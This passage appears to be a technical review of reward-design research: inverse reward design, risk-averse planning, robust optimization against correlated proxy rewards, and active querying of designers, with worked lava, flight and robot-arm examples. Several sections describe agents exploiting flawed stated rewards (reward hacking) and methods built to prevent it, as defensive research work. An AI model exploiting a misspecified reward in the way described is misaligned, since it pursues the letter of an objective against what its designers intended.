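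The step-by-step version is more cautious, and it did much better in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect this is because they sampled a limited number of rewards. The whole-trajectory version protects the robot only if a single sampled reward is suitably pessimistic about every kind of terrain, while the step-by-step version can rely on a different sampled reward for each kind.

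*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the method, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights.

### The worst compared with what?

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding 100 points to every trajectory doesn't change behaviour, so the posterior can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus a constant. Each sampled reward therefore includes an arbitrary constant. When the robot looked for the worst case, it mostly found the reward with the lowest constant, regardless of what that reward implied about lava. Planning on the average of the sampled rewards avoids this problem because the constants shift every option by the same amount.

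The remedy is to choose a reference point that all the candidates must value equally, and to measure everything else against it. The choice of reference point can reverse the decision, even when the candidates and their probabilities stay the same. If the robot fixes the value of crossing the lava at zero, the detour scores −3 under A, +2 under B and −3 under C. The detour's worst case is −3, so the robot crosses. If the robot fixes the detour at zero instead, crossing scores +3, −2 and +3. Its worst case is −2, so the robot takes the detour. The robot picks the option fixed at zero unless the alternative is better under every candidate. The earlier calculation, which compared −5 with −3, used standing still as the reference point, because every candidate gives zero points for taking no steps.

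Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting position.** When the robot is very unsure, it tries to stay where it is.
- **The average features of its behaviour in training.** When unsure, it tries to do something similar to what it did there.
- **The other trajectories available.** It looks for one that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training average worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it knew. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. For example, staying put is a sensible fallback for a robot in a park but a bad one for a car on a motorway.

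Hadfield-Menell drew a general lesson from this in the AXRP interview. If a designer wants the system to act differently when it doesn't know what she wants, she has to tell it what to do, because it can't work that out from information it lacks. So with inverse reward design, she doesn't have to list every hazard, but she still has to specify a fallback.

The fallback also bears on an objection from Filan, who would like powerful AI systems to be predictable. He finds a text editor that does exactly what he types easier to reason about than a search engine that guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell replied that predictable behaviour in complex settings is often predictably bad, and that a designer can use the reference point to specify the predictable part of the behaviour. This helps only if the designer can also predict when the robot will be unsure enough to fall back on the reference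 point.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of randomly generated grid maps on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The intended reward was for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The researchers compared a literal robot, which maximised the stated reward, with robots that combined risk-averse planning with one of the two approximations. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

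The robot could recognise terrain directly in two of the conditions. The side-effect condition had one feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, and the posterior did not determine the lava feature's weight.

In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors, each supplying three features. Cells that looked like target to one sensor and grass to the other were lava. Since the sensors had agreed in training, the robot kept candidate reward functions that relied on either sensor. It planned for the worst case among them, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

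In both conditions, the robots that inferred the intended reward touched lava less often than the literal robot. The results appear only as bar charts, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the improvement as reliable when the features identify the terrain.

The other two conditions were harder. For each cell, the robot saw only 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the hidden terrain. The designer's reward gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and did not include lava. Because the robot could not see terrain, the researchers had to express this reward in terms of the 50 numbers, which they did in two ways.

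One approach was to take 1,000 sample cells of dirt, grass and target and use linear regression to predict the reward from each cell's 50 numbers. The inference then worked about as well as it had with ready-made features, although nobody had told the robot that lava exists. Many ways of weighting the numbers produce the same behaviour on familiar terrain but give lava very different rewards. Because some of those rewards are very low, a risk-averse robot avoids lava.

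The other was to train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and to attach the reward to the label. Every method did much worse with these classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier has to give lava one of its three labels. If a map has several lava cells, the classifier is fairly likely to label at least one as the target, and the robot is then rewarded for going there.

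The inference also suffered because the robot was looking for a reward that was linear in the raw numbers, but had to explain behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It therefore had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour and estimate their uncertainty at the same time. With regression, finding suitable weights is much easier because the stated reward is already linear in the raw numbers.

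These experiments show that the calculation can work when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence about real designers, because the researchers drew the stated weights at random in the first two conditions and chose the values themselves in the others. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked to see the method used on a realistic problem with a reward written by a human. The researchers had also picked their planning method in the preliminary comparison, which used the same kinds of features as the first two conditions, so the results from those conditions may slightly overstate how well it works. A robot that never moved would score perfectly on avoiding lava, so that measure doesn't show how much caution interfered with the robot's task.

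Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note two limits of their methods. The methods solve a planning problem explicitly, which makes inference slow in complex environments. They also need at least one candidate reward that is reasonably close to the intended one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would come close enough.

### Avoiding the pot of gold

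A robot that avoids whatever it does not recognise will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar cell is equally likely to be lava, worth −5, or gold, worth +5, and the detour around it has a reward of −3. The risk-averse robot takes the detour. Compared with crossing the cell, this gains 2 points if the cell is lava and loses 8 if it is gold, an average loss of 3 points.

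Filan objected on AXRP that standard decision theory tells the robot to take the option with the better average. Hadfield-Menell answered that risk aversion stands in for knowledge missing from the starting probabilities, namely that unfamiliar things can be extremely bad but can rarely be equally good. If the bad cell were worth −50, crossing would average −22.5, and a robot that planned on the average would go round too. Filan pointed out that the more extreme values would have to be on the bad side, since allowing them in both directions would not be enough. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said that at that point it might be easier to change the planning rule than to keep adjusting the probabilities.

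On this view, risk aversion is a convenient shortcut that works best when the possible harm from unfamiliar situations far outweighs the possible benefit. A delivery robot in a volcanic park should probably avoid strange terrain, but a robot meant to explore would achieve very little that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the real remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed.

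### Planning against every correlated reward

The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also plans for the worst case, but without a posterior or a model of the designer. It needs a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving, and a number r between 0 and 1. It assumes that the intended reward has correlation r with the stated one across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. When r is 1, the two rewards rise and fall together exactly, and when r is 0, the stated reward is no guide to the intended one. The method then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward with that correlation.

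All the rewards in this set have the same average and the same spread under the reference policy. The reference policy therefore scores the same under every candidate reward, which gives the system a fixed reference point for measuring other policies.

The worst case has an exact formula. If the reference policy's own score is set to zero, a policy is sure to score at least

r G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

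G is the policy's average stated reward, rescaled so that the stated reward has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the policy and the reference policy divide their time among situations and actions. So the policy's score rises with the stated reward it gains, reduced by the factor r, and falls with any change in behaviour that does not contribute to that gain.

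Suppose the reference policy divides a robot's time equally among four corridors, and the stated reward is +1 in corridors 1 and 2 and −1 in corridors 3 and 4. Consider two new policies, one that splits its time equally between corridors 1 and 2 and one that stays in corridor 1. Both have G = 1. For the even split, χ² is also 1, so there is no penalty, and with r = 0.6 the worst case is 0.6. For the policy that stays in corridor 1, χ² is 3 and the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53. This is because a reward with a correlation of 0.6 can be negative in corridor 1 and positive in corridor 2, a difference that averages out under the reference policy because it spends equal time in both. So although the new policies have the same stated reward, only the even split is sure to improve on the reference policy.

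An earlier method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalises any departure from the reference policy, so it would also penalise the robot for the even split. Liu and colleagues prove that their formula gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, measured in units of the intended reward's spread. The bound holds if the intended reward has correlation r with the stated one and the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

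This last condition fails for lava if the reference policy has never touched it. A correlation measured elsewhere doesn't limit how bad lava could be, so in the worst case lava is arbitrarily bad, and so is the pot of gold. In inverse reward design, by contrast, lava can only be as bad as the worst candidate drawn, which was −5 in the example.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, watering tomatoes in a grid world, and training a language model on feedback. Each task had a flawed stated reward and a hidden true one. In the traffic task, the stated reward counted vehicle speed instead of commuting time. In the pandemic task, the stated reward left out political costs. The new method had better worst-case results than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward.

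Part of the advantage came from better estimation. The system has to estimate how much more often it visits each situation than the reference policy does, and the original ORPO trained its estimator too briefly. When Liu and colleagues trained that estimator for longer, ORPO's worst-case results also improved, and it spent less time in situations the reference policy never reached.

Their worst-case scores also leave out the hardest cases, the trajectories in which a policy entered situations that the reference policy had never visited. They reported separately how much time the policy spent in those situations. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but concede that the estimator may have missed rare ones. The scores therefore measure protection against misleading rewards in familiar situations, whereas Lavaland tested unfamiliar ones.

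Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r yet. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Like β, r expresses how far to trust the stated reward, and a designer who has overlooked something is unlikely to estimate it well. As a check, they sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their policies had higher and steadier average scores than ORPO's over a wide range of correlations, though the differences shrank as the correlation fell.

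If the set of possible rewards is too broad, the system becomes too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a linear version that considers only weighted sums of known features. It did best when they drew the worst case from the features in the stated reward, but it did worse when they used features from the true reward that it had not seen in training. The general version's performance barely dropped. The linear version avoids some unnecessary caution when it has the right features, but it gives less protection to a designer who has left one out.

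The linear version also outputs the weights of the worst-case reward, and a designer can read them to see where her stated reward is most vulnerable. The method cannot use that information because it keeps the stated reward, the reference policy and r fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest using the weights to decide what to ask a person next.

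## Asking the designer to choose between rewards

In the lava example, a robot that acts on the average crosses the lava and expects −2, because it gives a probability of 0.4 to reward B, under which crossing loses 5 points. The detour scores −3 whatever the designer intended. Suppose it first asks the designer whether lava is harmful, and she always answers correctly. If she says yes, it takes the detour for −3, and if she says no, it crosses for 0. Its expected score is then 0.4 × −3 = −1.2, so the answer is worth 0.8 points. If the question costs more than that in the designer's time, the robot should not ask. (A risk-averse robot, which would otherwise always take the detour, gains 1.8 points from the answer.)

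The answer is worth less if the designer makes mistakes. At 90% accuracy it is worth about 0.54 points, and below about 69% it is worth nothing, because crossing would still be better on average even after a "yes". A correct answer is also worth nothing if no decision depends on it. If the robot learned whether the designer minds grass, it would know whether C is right, but it would cross the lava either way.

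### What a final reward leaves out

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues describe a system that shows the designer a small menu of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The system updates its posterior as in inverse reward design, then builds the next menu.

The running example is a program that buys plane tickets for a designer, again called Alice. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her training environment has flights at $6, $7 and $8, and the $7 flight is nonstop. Suppose the other details are as follows. The last column is the price plus what Alice would pay to avoid any stop or overnight flying.

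| Price | Stops | Overnight | Full cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | $13 |

Alice first writes a reward that subtracts only the price, and the program picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and it correctly picks the $7 flight. She thinks she is done, but she has forgotten about night flights. If the program later has to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, it will wrongly buy the overnight one.

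Inverse reward design cannot recover the missing penalty. Even if Alice makes no mistakes about the training flights, her final reward shows only that the $7 flight is the best of the three. With a stop penalty of $5, that flight is the best for any night penalty below $6, including zero.

So the program offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One subtracts only the price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for flying overnight and leads to the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, so she picks the second reward. Both flights have one stop, so her choice implies that she would pay more than $2 to avoid a night flight. The penalty must therefore lie between $2 and $6.

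This works because the menu leaves out every reward that leads to the $7 flight. If the menu had included one, Alice would have chosen it, and the program would have learned nothing new. Small menus let the system ask about behaviour she would never choose from the full range. If four rewards lead to four different behaviours, a perfect designer's single choice among them has 4 possible results, but her choices between two at a time can reveal which of the 24 possible rankings she holds.

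A real answer would be weaker evidence. The two flights differ by only $1 in full cost, so under the error model with an accuracy parameter of β = 0.5, Alice has a 62% chance of picking the better reward.

Small menus also reduce the computation needed for inference. The original method had to sum over every reward the designer could have written, but here the sum covers only the rewards on the menu.

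### Choosing the most informative question

Mindermann and colleagues choose the menu with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intended reward:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | intended reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(answer) measures how unsure the system is about what the designer will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her intended reward, averaged over the candidates for that reward. This term is high when the designer would find the choice difficult.

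In the lava example, the three candidate rewards have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and β = 1. If the menu contains A and B, both rewards lead to the dirt route in training, so the designer can only pick at random. The system's uncertainty about her answer and her own uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the menu contains A and C, she has to compare the dirt route with the grass route. The system's uncertainty is then 0.94 bits and hers averages 0.84, so the gain is 0.10. A system that considered only its own uncertainty would ask about A and B, because that answer is harder to predict, and would learn nothing from it.

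In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) tested the formula on people, using questions about behaviour. They give the example of a robot that knows only that its user wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the range, it will ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, and she won't be able to tell them apart. The rival method in their study, volume removal, is designed to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. They proved that showing the same behaviour twice is a perfect question by that standard, although it is the worst possible question by the standard of information gain.

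Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, where participants also compared the final results, they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

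Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The system assigns each question a penalty and stops once no question would gain more information than its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal for a system that aims to maximize information gained minus penalties. However, the penalty must express the designer's time in bits, and the number of bits gained is a poor guide to how useful an answer is. For example, the menu of A and C gains 0.10 bits, but the robot would cross the lava after either answer.

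*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes the same criticism of earlier methods. It proposes learning the reward only as far as it affects something the designer cares about, such as how the reward ranks trajectories, and skipping questions that don't help with this. The method can use information about the deployment environment, which is useful if the designer knows that environment. But she often overlooks a hazard because she doesn't know where the system will operate.

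Checking every possible menu is impractical, because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the menu greedily. They start with a random reward, then repeatedly add the one that raises the information gain most until the menu is full. This takes about 500 evaluations, and in their tests it did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random menus. Using a small pool loses little, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The system plans for each reward in the pool beforehand, so it can choose menus and update its beliefs without further planning.

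The system is also greedy over time, since it picks each question without considering later ones. Bıyık and colleagues derive a guarantee for this method, assuming a finite list of possible questions and no sampling error. For example, a greedy sequence gains at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it has three times as many questions.

### Menus or sliders

Choosing from a menu of rewards can be hard even when the choice would be informative. If two rewards differ in many weights, each may lead to behaviour that is better in some respects and worse in others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also propose feature queries, in which the system fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. They imagine an interface with a slider for each free weight, so that she can watch the behaviour change as she moves it.

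The weights the system fixes determine what it can learn from Alice's answer. Suppose she has a slider for the night penalty. If the system fixes the stop penalty at 5, the program buys the $7 flight until the slider passes 6. She will set it below 6, and the system will learn nothing beyond what her final reward already showed. If the system fixes the stop penalty at 0, the program switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when the slider passes 2. She will set it above 2, and the system will learn the same thing it learned from the menu of two rewards.

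Alice only has to judge which flight is better, even if she doesn't know the right penalty, and the system interprets the slider's position by the flight it leads to. To calculate the information gain, the system considers 9 settings when one weight is free. When three are free, it considers 3 settings of each, for 27 possible rewards. Alice can move three sliders more easily than she could compare 27 complete flight plans.

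### Simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested these methods in two simulated settings. One had 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. The other was a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, where the robot had to stay near "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. The system usually started with a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions about a single training environment. After each answer, the researchers measured its regret in 100 new environments.

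To compare small menus with full inverse reward design, they cut the number of candidates to 10,000, which made the full method practical. A designer using the full method chose 20 times from all 10,000 candidates. The larger menus gave better results after the first question, but after about five questions small menus did better than the full method, even though the system picked their contents at random. By then the system had mostly identified the best training behaviour and could make progress only by asking about worse behaviour. Choosing menus for their information gain improved the results further, especially in later rounds, when a random menu was unlikely to address the little that remained uncertain.

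Feature queries worked well even with a single free weight. They worked best when the system chose both which weight to leave free and what values to give the fixed weights, but choosing only the free weight and setting the rest to zero was nearly as useful and took much less computation.

Questions about simple rewards also helped the system learn complicated ones. In one experiment, the intended reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features (for instance, a long stop might matter more on a night flight), but the designer saw only linear rewards. This can work because the system learns from the behaviour she prefers, and any reward that ranks those behaviours can explain her choice. When the system wrongly assumed that the intended reward was also linear, it became confident in the wrong answer, so its uncertainty fell but its regret stayed high.

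These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers simulated the designer's answers using the same error model that the system used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5, so the system's assumptions about her mistakes were exactly right. The simulated designer also answered large menus as accurately as small ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

The method also can't learn about features that are absent from the training environment, so if the map had no lava, no menu could help it distinguish A from B. This problem didn't arise in these simulations because the test environments had the same features as the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to reduce the problem by choosing the environments as well as the questions.

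Liampas takes a step in that direction in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). The system groups the environments it meets in use into batches, asks the designer the same question about each environment in a batch, and plans cautiously until it knows more. In a 12 × 12 grid world, with questions about a single environment, the system came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the intended reward. With several environments per question, it identified the reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. It needed about 40 answers when each new batch introduced features it had not seen before.

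The designer has to answer separately for each environment, so one question about ten environments takes ten answers. Liampas tried asking for a single answer for the whole batch, but the system then never settled on a reward. The cautious planner also sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, a problem known as blindness to success. The answers were again simulated.

### Asking about rewards or about behaviour

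Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking Alice to choose between rewards rather than between behaviours, even if she judges rewards by the behaviour they lead to. There are usually far fewer sensible rewards than possible trajectories, so good questions are easier to find. A designer who understands the features can set a weight directly. Every behaviour she sees is also the best one for some reward, so it is easier to understand than random movement.

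They didn't test whether asking about rewards works better than asking about behaviours, and the two kinds of question differ little when the menu has only two rewards. If the designer answers by watching what each reward leads to, she is still comparing two behaviours, and the only difference is that the system has restricted which ones it shows her.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this restriction without showing anyone a reward. The robot draws candidate rewards from its posterior, plans the best behaviour for each, and asks the user to choose between two of these behaviours. It also alters the environment to bring out the differences. In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per method on each of two tasks. On a delivery task, the median correlation between the learned reward and the one the researchers had assigned was 0.78, compared with 0.57 when the robot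 showed random behaviours in random environments. On a task of carrying a cup over a cluttered table, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In simulation, the random behaviours had been competitive on the delivery task. They were more varied, partly because they didn't have to reach the goal, and the simulated users had no trouble judging them. Real people found them harder to interpret. This supports the argument that purposeful behaviour is easier to judge. It is also a reason for caution about the earlier experiments, because their simulated designers never struggled to understand a question.

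There is some evidence that people can answer questions about features too. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan added such questions to comparisons of driving behaviour, and participants were comfortable with them despite limited technical backgrounds. All had at least a year's driving experience, so they knew what the features meant. Sliders can also be used to compare behaviours. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two videos of a robot serving a drink. The reward learned from these responses predicted their later answers better than one learned from plain choices.

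Questions about weights therefore seem most useful when the designer understands the features, which she often does if she wrote the reward herself. Someone who has only watched the robot is probably better off choosing between behaviours.

### Aiming questions at what the designer left unclear

Information gain depends on the system's estimate of what it doesn't know. If the system is wrongly confident about a feature, the expected gain from asking about it will be low. This can happen when a robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a table, and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup level that she pays no attention to a laptop. The arm passes over the laptop several times, and the robot may conclude that she doesn't mind.

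In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a way to detect such underspecified features, which the person's teaching did not properly cover. The robot then explained what was unclear and asked for new demonstrations. Their October 2026 follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced these demonstrations with choices between two behaviours, because the person had already struggled to demonstrate what she wanted.

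The robot first infers a distribution over the reward weights from the demonstrations. It then edits this distribution before asking anything:

- It keeps what it learned about features that the demonstrations covered well.
- It discards what it learned about underspecified features and treats their weights as unknown.
- It pulls the weights of irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, towards zero. A language model, GPT-5.2, decides by majority over ten attempts which features are irrelevant.

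Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. Because it leaves the underspecified weights highly uncertain, the questions with the highest information gain tend to be about those weights. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

In simulation, they compared the informed prior with a standard method that left the demonstrations' evidence unchanged. They used two tasks, carrying coffee and carrying a sharp utensil, and left one or two of the four relevant features underspecified, which gave 20 combinations. They measured how well the robot's 20 top-ranked trajectories scored on the intended reward. The informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The abstract's figure of "up to 30.8%" comes from a single combination after four questions.

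In simulation, when only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so her answers did not show how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

They then ran a study in which 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee. Each participant worked under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without explanations. In each condition, participants answered ten questions with the distance to the laptop underspecified and ten with the distance to a person underspecified.

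The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. The table shows the improvement over having neither as a standardised effect, which is the average gain divided by its spread across participants.

| Condition | Improvement over neither | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
|---|---|---|---|
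| Neither | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

A sentence naming the feature had about the same effect on the learned reward as the informed prior, and it made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. It did not significantly change whether participants felt the questions covered what mattered, and the differences in rank were not significant either. Some participants liked having a cue, but others wanted to weigh all the features themselves or did not know how much priority to give the one the robot had named.

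Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey had anticipated part of this in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022), where they argued that questions chosen to be informative can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering. In the coffee study, using the informed prior alone improved the questions but did not make them easier to answer or their purpose clearer.

Choosing was also less physically demanding than demonstrating. Participants in the explanation conditions rated physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for a separate group of 12 who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. They also rated overall workload lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

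The study shows that people can convey a reward the researchers have given them. Participants heard the four goals before each condition, including staying away from the laptop and the person, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. A simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told the system which feature was underspecified. In practice, the system would have to detect this itself, and in the simulations its mistakes in doing so lowered performance until it had enough answers to correct them. If the language model labelled a relevant feature irrelevant, the system would at first repeat the designer's omission. The system can only ask about features already on its list.

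Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. The arm had to keep away from a stove and a cat and avoid pointing the blade at the cat. They learned the rewards in simulation, using ten questions for each of three cases, then ran the top-ranked trajectories on the arm. With the informed prior, the knife kept clear of the cat and the stove whichever feature was underspecified. With the standard method, it passed much closer to the cat when the distance to the cat was underspecified, and closer to the stove when the distance to the stove was underspecified.

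When the direction of the blade was underspecified, all the methods did about equally well, even choosing questions at random. The available trajectories pointed the blade in many different directions, so almost any comparison was informative about its direction. But few trajectories kept clear of both the cat and the stove, so questions that could teach the robot to balance the two were rare.

In the stove case, the methods also differed more in their scores than they appeared to on the real arm. The stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass near the edge of the stove and still count as far away. Asking the designer more questions about that feature's weight would not have fixed how it measured distance.

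## Designing for one situation at a time and showing the designer failures

In the lava example, no question about the training map can distinguish reward A (lava is harmless) from reward B (each lava step loses 5 points), so the designer has to look at a different map. Suppose the robot shows her a map where it can cross lava in one step or go around it on dirt in three. When the robot asks for a reward that works there, she states B.

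On this map, her answer is informative. If she intends B, stating B leads to the detour, worth −3, while stating A or C leads across the lava, worth −5. Under the error model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with β = 1, she has a 79% chance of stating B. If she intends A or C, the detour wastes 3 points, and her chance of stating B is only 2%. The robot multiplies these chances by its prior probabilities (0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C) and rescales. B rises from 0.40 to about 0.96, while A falls to 0.03 and C to 0.01. Crossing the lava now averages about −4.8, so even a robot that plans for the average takes the detour. If she had stated A instead, B would have fallen to about 0.13.

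The example leaves open whether people can design rewards well one map at a time, and how a robot should find the map that matters.

### One reward for each environment

Designers usually look for a single reward that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed independent reward design, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. In the lava example, she can ignore lava on the first map and grass on the second. The robot combines her rewards by multiplying their likelihoods:

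P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ),

where w̃ᵢ is the reward she stated for environment Mᵢ.

The formula assumes that, given the intended reward, each stated reward depends only on its own environment, so the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. A designer who intends A has a 16% chance of stating C on the grass map. If she designs for two such maps, the formula gives only a 2.4% chance that she states C both times. But if she has misunderstood how penalties add up, she may well make the same mistake twice, and the robot will treat the repetition as strong evidence that she intends C. The robot could be misled in the same way if she copies the weights from one environment to the next.

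Ratner and colleagues had the robot plan for the average reward under the posterior. They wanted to make rewards easier to write, not to make the robot cautious. The robot could also use the same posterior for risk-averse planning.

Ratner and colleagues first recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw grid maps, each with a marked route, and moved sliders that set the weights until the robot followed the marked routes. In the independent condition, they did this for five maps one at a time. In the joint condition, they looked for one setting that worked on all five. No map contained every kind of terrain. The researchers then measured regret on 100 new maps.

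In a second study, 60 people set four weights that governed how far a simulated seven-joint robot arm stayed from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table as it moved around them.

In both studies, independent design was significantly faster and led to significantly less regret. On average, it took 51.4% less time and reduced regret by 69.8%, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease. Some of the reduction in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also treated the joint reward as evidence and planned with the resulting posterior. In the grid study this lowered the regret of joint design, but independent design still did significantly better.

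Everyone in the grid study did the independent condition first. Ratner and colleagues note that this may have slightly disadvantaged it, since participants had more practice by the time they reached the joint condition. Participants may also have been more tired by then. The arm study varied the order and found similar results, so the order probably doesn't explain the advantage of independent design.

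A more serious limit is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to produce, so that everyone would aim for the same thing. Participants therefore never had to decide what they wanted, and they could hardly overlook a hazard when the marked route already accounted for it. The studies measure how well people can turn a known behaviour into weights, which is only part of designing a reward.

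### When dividing the work stops helping

Ratner and colleagues ran three more studies on grid maps, with 80 participants each, to find out when independent design helps. Across these studies, independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than in the first two studies.

One study varied how many of the five kinds of terrain appeared on each map. Independent design did better than joint design when maps had three or four kinds, and about the same when they had two or five. When every map has all five, the designer has to balance all of them each time, so dividing the task doesn't simplify it. Both methods are easy with only two kinds because there is just one trade-off.

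Another study varied the number of maps from three to nine. Independent design led to less regret and was easier to use throughout, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps. With more maps, writing a separate reward for each one takes longer too.

The remaining study varied how many different rewards would produce the marked route. Participants spent less time on a map when many rewards worked, but those maps also give less information about the intended reward. Regret was highest when many rewards worked on each map and many worked on all of them at once. When few rewards worked on each map, independent design no longer had significantly lower regret. Independent design is most useful when each environment is simple but a reward that works in all of them is hard to find.

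### When the separate rewards conflict

Multiplying likelihoods can go badly wrong if the error model does not fit. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that books flights for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones, so the assistant has one reward that weights time nine times as heavily as price and another that weights price nine times as heavily as time.

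Suppose the assistant considers those two rewards and a third that weights both equally, with the weights adding up to 10 in each case. It treats both pieces of evidence as stated rewards, with β = 1 and one possible statement for each flight. After multiplying the likelihoods, it is virtually certain that Alice weights time and price equally, so it books the $2 flight. But if she did weight them equally, the chance of her asking for the shortest flight would be about one in three million, as would the chance of her asking for the cheapest. The equal weighting is the most probable candidate only because one of the two statements is even less likely under each of the others.

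Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should conclude that at least one of its assumptions is wrong, keep rewards that favour each of the four flights, and ask Alice before booking. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, treats the two statements as if they served two different intended rewards, then looks for rewards that would produce behaviour in between. This gives a broader posterior, which is safer if a statement is misleading but less informative if both are sound. They tested the method only in a toy environment.

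### Proposing the next environment

In Ratner and colleagues' studies, the researchers picked the environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system picks them. It looks for edge cases, environments in which the current reward produces behaviour the designer rejects, so that she can revise the reward before deployment.

They describe the design process itself as a decision problem. Its state consists of the environments the designer has considered so far and the intended reward, which is hidden from the system. The system acts by proposing another environment, and the designer responds with a new or revised reward. The system uses each response to update its posterior. Ideally, it would choose the set of environments 𝓜 that leads to the best behaviour in deployment. For a linear reward, the objective is

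max over 𝓜 of E[w* · φ(ξ(w, M))],

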